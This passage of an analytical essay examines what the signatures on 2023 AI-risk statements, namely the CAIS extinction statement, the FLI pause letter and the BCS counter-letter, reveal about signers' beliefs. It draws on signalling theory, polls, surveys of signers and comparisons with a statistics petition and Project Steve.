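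This defense works only if the signers share an opinion that some informed people reject. Some informed people do seem to reject it. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk" of extinction, although he respected Hinton and Bengio and meant to keep an open mind. He would presumably reject even the weakest reading. It is less clear that the signers share the opinion, because Schneier, who signed, did not hold it either. An account of what every signer believed would have to leave out extinction, and would amount to little more than that AI is a serious danger to society.

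The larger problem is how readers interpret a short text. The AI professor Nello Cristianini, writing in Freethink, supported reducing any risk and was willing to work on it himself, but he thought the wording was bound to cause alarm and should have been more specific. His complaint concerns the gap between what a careful signer accepts and what an ordinary reader understands. The defense covers only the minimum that signers agree on, and the Center's own headline went beyond that minimum.

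The Center could have kept the short sentence and still learned how its signers differed by adding an optional box to the sign-up form for their estimates of the probability. It could then have published the range. Some executives would have left the box blank, but a few hundred answers would have shown whether the typical signer's estimate was closer to Aaronson's or to Yudkowsky's.

Bengio's FAQ contains a more detailed questionnaire, which he invited everyone to try, especially people with relevant expertise. It asks for the probability of four statements, assuming no major change in regulation:

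- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defenses will protect us.

The approximate risk of catastrophe is then

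P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D))

Suppose a signer puts A at 0.8 and the other three at 0.5. Her risk is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 30%, where 0.75 is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. A second signer who differs only in putting A at 0.1 gets just under 4%. Answers like these would show that the two disagree only about when superhuman AI will arrive. They would also have tested the guess by Lazar and colleagues, which was largely about A.

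### Polls that allowed people to disagree

On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the launch, Elsey and Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans online about the sentence and analyzed 2,407 responses. They recruited from a pool of volunteers, but the invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so interest in AI was not a reason to take part. After adjusting the results to represent US adults, they estimated that 59% agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When they asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favor and 22% opposed.

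The pollsters also asked respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say there was no chance. Since 26% disagreed with the statement and only 13% put the chance at zero, at least half of those who disagreed must have thought extinction possible, so disagreeing with the statement is not the same as denying the risk. Agreement doesn't imply much anxiety either, because 68% of adults worried about AI's negative effects only a little in daily life, or not at all.

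I would not put much weight on the 15%. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities offered verbal answers instead of asking for a percentage, and an estimated 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely". The form of the question is a likelier explanation for the difference than a large change in public opinion within a few months. Elsey and Moss warn that people who answer in percentages may not fully grasp what those percentages imply. Agreement with the sentence also varied between polls. In one by the AI Policy Institute, 70% of US voters agreed with nearly the same wording, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*.

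Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. In this sample, 31.2% disagreed with the statement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their reasons into themes, with some people giving more than one. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more, while 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet. Many had taken "alongside" to mean "equal to", and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". The researchers noted that other people might take the word to mean "in roughly the same class", or only "part of the same portfolio", and that people who objected to the comparison might still support action on AI.

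These polls surveyed the general public, and nobody seems to have asked a sample of AI researchers whether they agree or disagree with the same sentence. The polls do show how differently people can respond to the same words. One respondent disagreed with the statement because they did not believe that AI posed an extinction risk, though they wanted people to use and monitor it carefully. Schneier's opinion is close to that, but he signed the statement.

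## What signing cost in 2023 and whom it served

Signing the extinction statement took about a minute and cost no money. According to economic theory, a signature this easy to give can still be informative if people who hold the view are much more willing to sign than people who don't. Some critics gave the signatures little weight, especially those of executives whose companies stood to gain from the attention.

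### Costly signals and cheap talk

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. In its example, some applicants produce 1 and others 2, and education costs the less productive group twice as much, counting time and mental strain as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain degree and 1 to everyone else, and the degree costs the less productive applicants 1.5 and the others 0.75. Because the degree raises pay by 1, only the more productive applicants get it. The employer can then use it to tell the two groups apart perfectly, even if nobody learned anything useful from it.

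If the degree costs everyone the same, nobody takes it at 1.5 and everybody takes it at 0.5, so the employer learns nothing in either case. A high cost alone doesn't make a signal informative, which is why Spence called the difference in cost between the groups his "critical assumption".

A statement can be informative even if the speaker gives up nothing to make it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company deciding which of two jobs to give Sally, who knows her own ability. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people find it stressful, she has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily check her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

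*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case between these extremes, where the speaker wants the listener to believe something slightly above the truth. Precise claims fail because the listener subtracts a little for exaggeration and the speaker then adds a little more. Rough categories can still inform the listener, because moving up a whole category may be a bigger exaggeration than the speaker wants. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the listener can learn.

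Communication can break down even when speakers and listeners have identical interests. If listeners ignore everything, speakers may as well babble, and their babbling then justifies ignoring them (Sobel 2007, *Signaling Games*). Readers who dismiss every signature because signing requires no sacrifice treat the list as babble. Farrell and Rabin think such a breakdown makes no sense when people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. Listeners normally start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Farrell and Rabin also observe that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts. Most people would probably feel uncomfortable signing a statement they thought false, and only those who don't believe the statement would feel that discomfort.

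### How publicity changes what a signature shows

Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 200 (20%) hold a view and 800 do not. All 1,000 are asked to sign a statement of that view. The table gives three invented cases.

| | Holder's chance of signing | Non-holder's chance of signing | Holders who sign | Non-holders who sign | Likelihood ratio | Share of signers who hold the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
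| Little to gain by signing | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 71% |
| Favorable publicity draws in non-holders | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 | 200 | 2 | 33% |
| Signing is harder for everyone | 0.25 | 0.025 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 71% |

Before it is known whether a given person signed, the odds that she holds the view are 1 to 4. If holders are 10 times as likely to sign as non-holders, her signature raises the odds to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. If favorable publicity makes non-holders five times as likely to sign as before, holders are only twice as likely to sign as non-holders, and her signature raises the odds only to 2 to 4, a probability of about 33%. The list would then have more than twice as many names, but most signers wouldn't believe what they signed.

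In the last case, making it harder to sign halves the number of names, but each signature is exactly as informative as in the first case. Publicity would presumably attract some extra holders too. If it raised holders' chance of signing from 0.5 to 0.7, the ratio would be 2.8 and about 41% of signers would be holders, still far below 71%.

Nobody has measured these chances for the extinction statement. They probably differed among executives, academics and celebrities, because a person who did not believe the statement had different reasons to sign it in each group.

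### Executives

Critics had several explanations for why an executive might want people to believe in the danger, including publicity. Two months before the launch, the technology columnist Brian Merchant had argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position, as the Los Angeles Times noted. Calo agreed in Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing". If people believe AI is powerful enough to end humanity, businesses and schools will fear being left behind without it. HeraldNet's column *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself* cites DeepMind as a precedent. Its founders spoke openly about the existential threat when they raised money from investors such as Peter Thiel more than a decade ago.

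Other critics suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their industry to suit themselves. Ng said in October 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", meaning AI software that anyone can download and modify, and were creating fear of extinction for that reason. He worried most about licensing, which he thought would "crush innovation", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). A slow and expensive licensing process could put a start-up out of business while only inconveniencing Google. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that the Center's funding was opaque and speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times, which reported his remarks, added that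 social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation in the past and then had a say when lawmakers wrote it.

Calo also thought the warning was a distraction. AI was already making errors, helping governments and companies watch people, and displacing workers. Companies would have to spend real money to address these problems, he said, while talking about a hypothetical threat required "far less sacrifice". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that big technology companies used to promote their products, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

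An executive would get all of these benefits whether or not they believed the sentence. If the benefits were large, executives' signatures fit the second row of the table better than the first.

The sentence seemed to be about future AI systems, so it probably drove few people away from ChatGPT. This weakens the defenders' reply that a warning about one's own product is against one's interest, as it would be for an airline that warned of crashes. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, denied seeking regulatory capture after LeCun accused him and other chief executives of "massive corporate lobbying", according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. A cynical executive would have denied it too, so the denial is almost no evidence of his motives.

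The behavior of other executives is better evidence. If talk of extinction helped anyone selling AI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in advanced AI, should have joined in. But Nadella told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI matching human abilities, and Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven in a New Yorker profile later that year. They may have had other reasons to play down the danger, such as fear that a slowdown would hurt sales. Still, clearly not every executive saw the warning as free advertising, which makes the critics' explanation less convincing for those who signed.

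Executives' statements from before they had much to sell are also relevant. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was founded, Altman published his remark about superintelligence threatening humanity's existence. He could not have been promoting ChatGPT, though DeepMind's example suggests that such talk could already help a founder raise money. In November 2023, when he had a successful product, he told an interviewer that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". He may have said this and still signed the statement in May because he thought extinction unlikely but possible, or because the warning was useful in May and inconvenient by November.

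### Academics and public figures

The charge of regulatory capture doesn't explain why about 100 professors signed. A professor without ties to an AI company gains nothing when OpenAI's competitors need a license, and might find it harder to do research if the rules covered universities. Some professors do have such ties, and the list of signatories doesn't show who consults for a company or owns shares in one. But Calo suggested other ways academics could benefit. A technology that might end the world makes the people who study it look important, and he expected much of the response to consist of workshops, white papers and donations to computer science labs. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, dismissed the statement as "a 'look at me' by software people".

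These benefits give an individual academic little reason to sign something false. If the warning brought more money and prestige to AI research, a professor would share in them whether or not she signed. Her signature would also add little to the attention the launch received, unlike Altman's or Hinton's. And by signing, she risked looking foolish to colleagues who agreed with LeCun or Bender. A professor who believed the statement might accept that risk to warn people, but one who didn't would gain almost nothing by signing. A typical professor's signature is therefore probably better evidence of belief than a chief executive's.

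Hinton's case is unusual because he also left his job. He told Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, and he called this a data point that did not fit the "conspiracy theory". Leaving a well-paid job is evidence of sincerity, but Hinton gave up less than his reply suggests. In December 2025 he told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving anyway. His reply to Ng is still reasonable, because a famous scientist about to retire had little to gain from Google's marketing, and he was warning people about a technology he had spent his life developing.

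LeCun wrote that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their businesses by banning open research and open models, so he wasn't accusing Hinton of dishonesty either. He may have been right about the effect of their warnings, but a signer can't have been motivated by a benefit to somebody else that he neither expected nor wanted. The critics may also have had something to gain. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its AI models and would have suffered from restrictions on them, and Ng had co-founded an AI education company.

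Public figures such as Grimes and the former state supreme court justice whom Calo mentions had no obvious commercial interest in the statement. Worrying about AI sells a musician few extra records, if any. Signing may have helped the member of Congress with voters who shared the worry. Most of the others had almost nothing to gain or lose by signing, so they probably meant it in some sense. But people with little at stake also have little reason to read the text carefully, and even Schneier, who knew far more about technology than most of them, gave too little thought to the word "extinction".

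### Whether believers would have stopped building

PC Gamer ridiculed the executives with the headline *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*, and many people had the same reaction. Lazar and colleagues made the point seriously, arguing that leaders who thought the danger was imminent should shut down their data centers.

The standard reply is that one company would achieve little by stopping alone. Suppose an executive puts the chance of extinction at 10% if every company carries on. If she closes hers, her staff and customers will go to rivals, and the chance may fall only to 9.9%, or even rise to 10.5% if her company was the most careful. If all the leading companies stopped together, it might fall to 2%. She would have a strong reason to want a joint halt and almost none to stop alone. Hinton took a similar view of the industry in May 2023. MIT Sloan reported him as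 saying that under capitalism Google could not be stopped from competing with Microsoft, and that competition between countries made the technology's development "inevitable".

How much the executives' behavior counts against their sincerity depends on how many people who believed the sentence would have kept building. Assume that all non-believers would have. If 90% of believers would have too, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, and someone who began with even odds that an executive believed the sentence should lower that probability only to 47%. If 10% of believers would have, it should fall to 9%. The reply that others would build the technology anyway makes the higher figure plausible, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants to carry on. Hinton called it "the normal excuse" when he told the New York Times how he consoled himself about his life's work. The reply was weaker for OpenAI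 than for most companies, because OpenAI led the field in early 2023 and its rivals were hurrying to catch up. Some of them might have slowed down if OpenAI had stopped.

The reply also implies that a sincere executive should welcome rules that bind every company. The record is mixed. Calo noted that Altman had warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if regulations there became too burdensome. In 2024 OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most powerful models. These examples don't fit well with the theory that the companies wanted heavy regulation to crush smaller rivals. They also don't fit well with great alarm among executives, unless they thought these particular rules were bad.

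Hassabis went further in July 2026, when he proposed an AI standards body modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory organization. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he had spent months quietly briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other AI companies, and he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. A worried executive who couldn't make his competitors slow down by himself would propose something like this, but an executive who wanted a say in the rules officials write might do the same, so the proposal hardly helps to decide between the two explanations.

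A different text might have helped distinguish executives who feared extinction from those who wanted publicity in 2023. The technology journalist Natasha Lomas, whom Salon quotes, complained that the statement lobbied policymakers to focus on reducing risk and didn't call for a pause in development. The Center could have asked chief executives to promise to stop training more powerful systems if their main rivals did the same. An executive who feared extinction would have given up some profit for a large gain in safety. One who wanted publicity would have had a much stronger reason not to sign, because he would have risked his business to prevent something he didn't expect to happen.

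## The March 2023 pause letter and its signers' own reasons

Two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors". But signing did not commit anyone to anything, and most signers had no training run to stop.

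The letter is about 590 words long, some 27 times the length of the extinction statement, so readers have many more points to disagree with. It calls for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs don't pause quickly, and for labs and outside experts to spend the pause writing protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also lists seven policies, including watermarks, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The letter asks whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs or risk "loss of control of our civilization". A signer might have cared about only one of these proposals or concerns.

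Few signers had any say in the wording. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else first heard of the letter when asked to sign it, and could either accept the whole text or decline.

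### The count and the false names

Anyone could sign through a form on the Institute's website. Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) put the number of signers at over 1,100 on 29 March. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reported more than 1,800. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, which seems to date from the same week, reported more than 30,000. The Institute claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors on its FAQ page, but staff kept updating the page and may have added those figures later. The lower totals probably count the names on display, and the higher ones the forms submitted.

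Later figures are also inconsistent. *Why They're Worried* reports over 50,000 signatures after less than two months, The Guardian (2023) reported more than 30,000 in September, and the Institute's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. Staff may have rejected some 18,000 submissions as duplicates or fakes, or the 50,000 figure may have been wrong. The total has hardly changed since September 2023, though AI has advanced a great deal and many people have become more worried about it. Most people sign a letter while it is in the news, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to later changes in opinion.

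Some of the early signatures were fake. Someone had shared the letter on social media before the planned launch, and pranksters found the form. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list before the launch. Anthony Aguirre of the Institute told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that staff had removed them and tightened their checks. Altman's name then appeared again, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *FLI open letter*, a commenter copied out an entry for Xi Jinping of the "Poeple's Republic of China". Another entry was for LeCun, who said on Twitter that he hadn't signed. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that other people had also been listed without their agreement.

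The form had apparently been adding names automatically, and staff deleted fakes as they noticed them. A LessWrong commenter who had helped run an earlier petition described a slower method, in which he or a colleague read every name before it went up and checked the doubtful ones. The Future of Life Institute soon stopped displaying new signatures until its staff could catch up, though it kept collecting them, and said it had directly verified the names near the top. A later notice from the Institute describes two levels of checking. For a "verified" signature, staff have been in direct contact with the signer or found a public declaration. Other published signatures go through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review.

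Before these changes, the famous names that made the letter newsworthy were also the least reliable, because they were the most likely to be faked. People who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that they "didn't trust any of it". Better checks could confirm that Bengio had signed, but not how much of the letter he or the other signers agreed with.

### What early signers told two students

Some genuine signers expressed reservations almost immediately. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often writes about AI, said the letter wasn't perfect but "the spirit is right". Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, tweeted that he didn't think a six-month pause, the letter's main request, was "the best idea". The Institute says in its FAQ that not all signatories "agree with us a hundred percent" and adds, "that's OK".

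For a course paper, *Why They're Worried*, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked early signers why they had signed the letter. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers, who came from five continents. The contributors included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

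The students asked each signer for half an hour to discuss the letter, how far they agreed with it, and their hopes and fears for AI. Signers without the time could fill in one of two forms instead. The longer form included questions about why they had signed and what they had wanted to happen. Both forms included statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I believe that an AI Moratorium is necessary" and "I believe that an AI Moratorium will happen". Only about 16 people seem to have contributed through a form alone, so the answers in the signers' own words are more useful than the ratings.

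Almost none of the contributors had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer had expected a pause. Some did want one. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". Others rejected much of what they had signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

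Schneier had overlooked the importance of one word in the letter, but Vardi signed knowing that he disagreed. He valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is "too important to leave it to the free market". Baeza-Yates signed because the main signatories gave the letter "a potential for public impact". He might not have signed without them, so his signature doesn't independently confirm theirs. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators and said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference by themselves. Reiner thought the letter gave cautious companies "some cover".

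Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said he signs such a document if he agrees with it on average. Some people have a stricter rule. One commenter on LessWrong doubted that any protocol could make future AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt, so he would not sign a letter that called for one. He wrote that if the pause happened and labs announced such protocols, they could fairly ask why he had signed. Another commenter did not sign because he thought pausing work on larger systems would push researchers toward new methods, which he considered more dangerous. He believed that very dangerous AI was coming and that people were "extremely not ready for it", so he was probably more alarmed than most of the signers the students interviewed. In the earlier formula, the strict rule lowers s1 because it keeps worried people off the list, and Rosman's rule raises s0 because it lets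 in people who reject the main request.

The students acknowledged that nobody had peer-reviewed their paper and that its sample was exceptionally small, with "unabashed sampling bias". The respondents had selected themselves twice, first by signing the letter and then by replying. Signers with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves than those who agreed with the letter and had little to add. The paper also uses phrases like "almost none" and "a large majority" instead of numbers. Suppose that 33 of the 37 respondents had not expected a pause. The share of everyone emailed who had not expected one would then be 23% if all 106 people who didn't reply had expected a pause, and 97% if none of them had.

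The early signers may also differ from the later ones. The Institute had personally approached hundreds of the early signers, while most of the later ones found the form on their own. Seeking out a letter takes more enthusiasm than agreeing to an emailed request, so a larger share of the later signers may well have believed in the pause.

Hindsight may also have shaped the signers' answers. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when the companies had plainly not paused and critics had spent a month ridiculing the letter. By then, it was more comfortable to claim never to have expected a pause. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, made the same claim to the Guardian in September. But at least some supporters had not expected a pause even at the start. Mostaque expressed his doubts at the launch, and a commenter on LessWrong wrote within days that the benefit would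 be the headline about industry leaders agreeing, "not the actual pause".

### The signers of a statistics petition

A larger survey from another field makes up for some of these weaknesses. In 2019 Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane wrote a comment for Nature that urged scientists to abandon the term "statistical significance". Researchers usually call a result significant if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. *Abandon / retire statistical significance* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, included the three researchers' request for names and their offer to send a draft to anyone interested. So many people were interested in the comment that Nature suggested keeping three authors and adding the rest as signatories, and 854 people eventually signed.

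Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2019), in *Petitions in scientific argumentation*, then asked the signers why they had signed. They emailed all 854 an anonymous questionnaire with ten multiple-choice questions, which each person could answer only once. They sent no reminders, and 248 people (29%) replied, compared with 26% for the students. Respondents could choose more than one expected benefit of signing. Of those who replied, 83% had thought it would draw attention to the argument, and 31% that it would make the argument more convincing.

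| How far respondents agreed with the comment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With every word and claim | 38 | 15% |
| With the large majority of it | 96 | 39% |
| With the majority of it | 97 | 39% |
| With a minority of it, but it was worth supporting | 3 | 1% |
| Had not read it, other answer or no answer | 14 | 6% |

The low figure for complete agreement is to be expected with a long text. If a sympathetic reader has a 90% chance of accepting each of ten claims, independently of the rest, she has only a 35% chance of accepting all ten. But 93% of respondents accepted at least most of the comment. Only three were in Vardi's position, which suggests that signers like him may be rarer than a reader of the students' paper would guess. The students write that few interviewees said they signed because they agreed with all or even most of the letter, but an interviewee could agree with most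 of it and still give publicity as the reason for signing. The comment also made one main proposal, whereas the pause letter combined several, and one person might well not support them all.

Even so, the 854 signatories disagreed a good deal. About 17% of respondents had signed after reading only a summary. About 39% were at least a little concerned that abandoning statistical significance might make the scientific literature worse overall. Only 38% thought the proposal suited all fields of science, and six people thought it was mostly not appropriate yet, though they had publicly asked for it.

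Hardwicke and Ioannidis also examined signers' own work. In a random sample of 100 signers, 62 had published an article with quantitative data in 2018, and 43 of those had used "significant" in its statistical sense, or a variant, in their latest such article. As with the executives who kept building AI, this doesn't prove insincerity. The signers may have changed their minds after publishing, or reviewers may have insisted on the term.

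Ioannidis had publicly opposed the proposal, but respondents chose from fixed answers, and he and Hardwicke published the complete results. They say they can't tell whether keen supporters were more or less likely to reply. Their survey was also about statistics, and signers of a letter on AI may have behaved differently. Still, both studies found that many people sign mainly to get a subject noticed.

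### What the names did show

Counting everyone who signed the pause letter as a supporter of a pause can overstate support among the signers, because some may have signed for other reasons. Suppose the Institute asked 1,000 researchers to sign, and 300 of them wanted the public to pay more attention to the speed of AI development. Of those 300, 100 also favored a six-month pause, and nobody else did. If 40% of the 300 signed, regardless of their view on the pause, and 1% of the other 700 signed too, the list would have 127 names. Of these signers, 120 would want more public attention, but only 40, or 31%, would favor the pause. A signature would still be some evidence of support for a pause, since only 10% of the whole group favored one.

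These numbers are invented, but the students' interviews suggest that something similar happened. Everyone they heard from thought that companies were developing AI too fast, and nobody wanted to leave it entirely to the free market. Winfield compared the industry with the railways, where nobody would dream of moving fast and breaking things. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge wouldn't "just build a bridge and let the public try it". The most common reason for this unease was that developers did not understand how their own systems worked. Most interviewees also mentioned job losses, and many talked about misinformation and fraud.

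The list therefore showed that experienced people in the field were worried enough about the pace of AI development to sign a letter that many of them considered flawed. ITPro's headline, "Tech pioneers call for six-month pause", described the letter accurately but was a poor guide to what the signers expected or, in some cases, wanted.

The signature total also combined people who shared the worry but wanted opposite policies. Perilli wanted rules that would let outsiders examine the data and methods behind new models, but he did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, a software researcher who feared human extinction, thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and said that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to try.

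The students spoke almost only to signers, so their paper can't show how many other researchers had the same worry. Some of the letter's fiercest critics shared it. Emily Bender, whose paper on large language models is the first that the letter cites, called the letter "dripping with #Aihype". But she pointed out that she and her co-authors had warned in 2020 against the "head-long rush to ever larger language models". One of those co-authors, Timnit Gebru, complained that the Institute had ignored the badly paid Africans traumatized by their work on existing AI systems. Winfield, who signed, was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. The signatures therefore don't give an accurate count of the experts who thought in 2023 that AI companies were being reckless, since Bender and Gebru didn't sign, or of the pause's supporters, since Baeza-Yates and Mostaque signed without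 supporting it.

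## Opposing petitions on AI, evolution and climate

People who disagree with a signed statement can circulate their own, as BCS, the British professional body for information technology (formerly the British Computer Society), did in the summer of 2023. Its staff wrote and circulated an open letter to counter what its press release called "AI doom". *The future of AI* opens with the words "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and predicts that AI will be a "transformative force for good" if people make the right decisions about it. The rest is about Britain. It calls for professional standards, a code of conduct and properly funded regulation, and expresses the hope that "Coded in Britain" will become a byword for ethical AI. By 14 July, five weeks after the first invitations, 1,374 people had signed, nearly four times as many as had signed the extinction statement at its launch.

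The BBC covered the new letter under the headline *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*, less than two months after its headline about experts warning of extinction. Readers who took "experts" to mean the whole field would have concluded that the field had changed its mind. Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, encouraged that reading by saying the letter showed that "the tech community" did not expect AI to end in a nightmare of "evil robot overlords".

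### Could the same person sign both AI statements?

How far the BCS letter contradicts the extinction statement depends largely on the word "if" in the letter. A semicolon separates the denial that AI is an existential threat from the condition about making the right decisions. On a strict reading, the condition applies only to the good that AI will do, and the denial has no exceptions. The sentence could also be read more loosely to mean that AI won't destroy us as long as we manage it well, and many people who signed the extinction statement would agree with that.

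"Threat" is also vague. Most people would say flying is not dangerous and also want airlines to make preventing crashes a priority. These opinions are consistent, since inspections and training are part of why flying is safe. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1% could call it no threat in everyday speech and still want governments to work on it.

| Opinion | Would sign the extinction statement? | Would sign the BCS letter? |
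|---|---|---|
| Extinction is more likely than not | Yes | No |
| The chance is about 0.1%, and precautions are worthwhile | Probably | Perhaps |
| There is no chance, and AI will do great good | No | Yes |
| There is no chance, but AI will do more harm than good | No | No |

Bruce Schneier, who signed the extinction statement without expecting extinction, could also have signed the first half of the BCS sentence without changing his views. Emily Bender, who rejected talk of extinction but accused AI companies of doing real harm, might well have refused to sign either. Even if everyone in the field had received both texts and answered honestly, the two lists of signatories would not have divided the field into two opposing camps.

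Nobody is known to have signed both the BCS and Center for AI Safety statements. The July copy of the BCS list has 55 names, and the press release adds four, including Austin Tate, an emeritus professor of AI at Edinburgh. None of these 59 people is on the Center's list as it stood in October 2024. But BCS published only a selection of the signers who agreed to be named, and the Center's list is selective too, so some of the other 1,300 or so BCS signers may have signed both.

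### What the difference between two counts measures

The BCS letter had about 1,000 more names than the extinction statement but roughly 29,000 fewer than the pause letter, which had appeared four months earlier and also warned of a danger to civilization. Using the longer list to judge which side most experts were on would therefore give opposite answers, depending on which warning was compared with the BCS letter.

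Suppose that in a field of 100,000 people, 60% agree with a warning about AI and 30% agree with a letter that rejects it. One in ten people who receive a text they agree with will sign it, and nobody signs a text they disagree with.

| People reached | Names on the warning | Names on the counter-letter |
|---|---|---|
| Warning 5,000, counter-letter 50,000 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Warning 50,000, counter-letter 5,000 | 3,000 | 150 |

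Opinion is the same in both rows. In the first, the less popular text is ahead by 1,200 names because its organizers have a longer mailing list. In the second, the organizers have swapped mailing lists, and the warning is ahead by 2,850. Readers could tell from the counts which view was more popular only if both texts had reached the same number of people and those who agreed with each text were equally likely to sign it.

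The real organizers reached different people. BCS has around 70,000 members, and 24 of the 55 entries on its July list mention a BCS post or grade of membership. Hendrycks and his colleagues at the Center started with a few famous researchers and worked outward. At the University of Edinburgh, which has one of Britain's oldest AI departments, BCS got signatures from Tate and Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning. The Center's list has only one person from Edinburgh, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. These signatures are not enough to conclude that Edinburgh's computer scientists sided with BCS.

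BCS also counted everyone who signed, whereas the Center counted only the names it chose to publish. In *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*, Taylor (2023) described the BCS signers as "international technologists", though she added that most were based in the UK. The signers included a journalist who ran a think tank and a professor of immersive art, as well as AI researchers such as Bundy.

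### Project Steve

American defenders of evolution had faced a rival list years earlier, and their response was better than compiling a longer one. In 2001 the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that promotes the idea that an intelligent designer shaped living things, published *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism* as an advertisement in the New York Review of Books. It responded to a claim, made on behalf of a public television series, that "virtually every reputable scientist in the world" supported Darwinian evolution. The signers said they were skeptical that random mutation and natural selection could account for the complexity of life, and called for careful examination of the evidence. But "virtually every" refers to a share of scientists, so a few dozen or even a thousand exceptions may be compatible with it.

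The College Fix's *More than 1,000 scientists sign ‘dissent from Darwinism’ statement* reported that the list had grown to 1,043 names. People kept asking the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), a nonprofit that defends the teaching of evolution, to compile thousands of names in reply. NCSE's *Project Steve* explains that its staff could easily have done so, but did not want the public to think that "who has the longer list" decides scientific questions. They instead collected signatures only from scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie, Esteban or Étienne. They chose the name to honor Stephen Jay Gould, an evolutionary biologist who had died in 2002.

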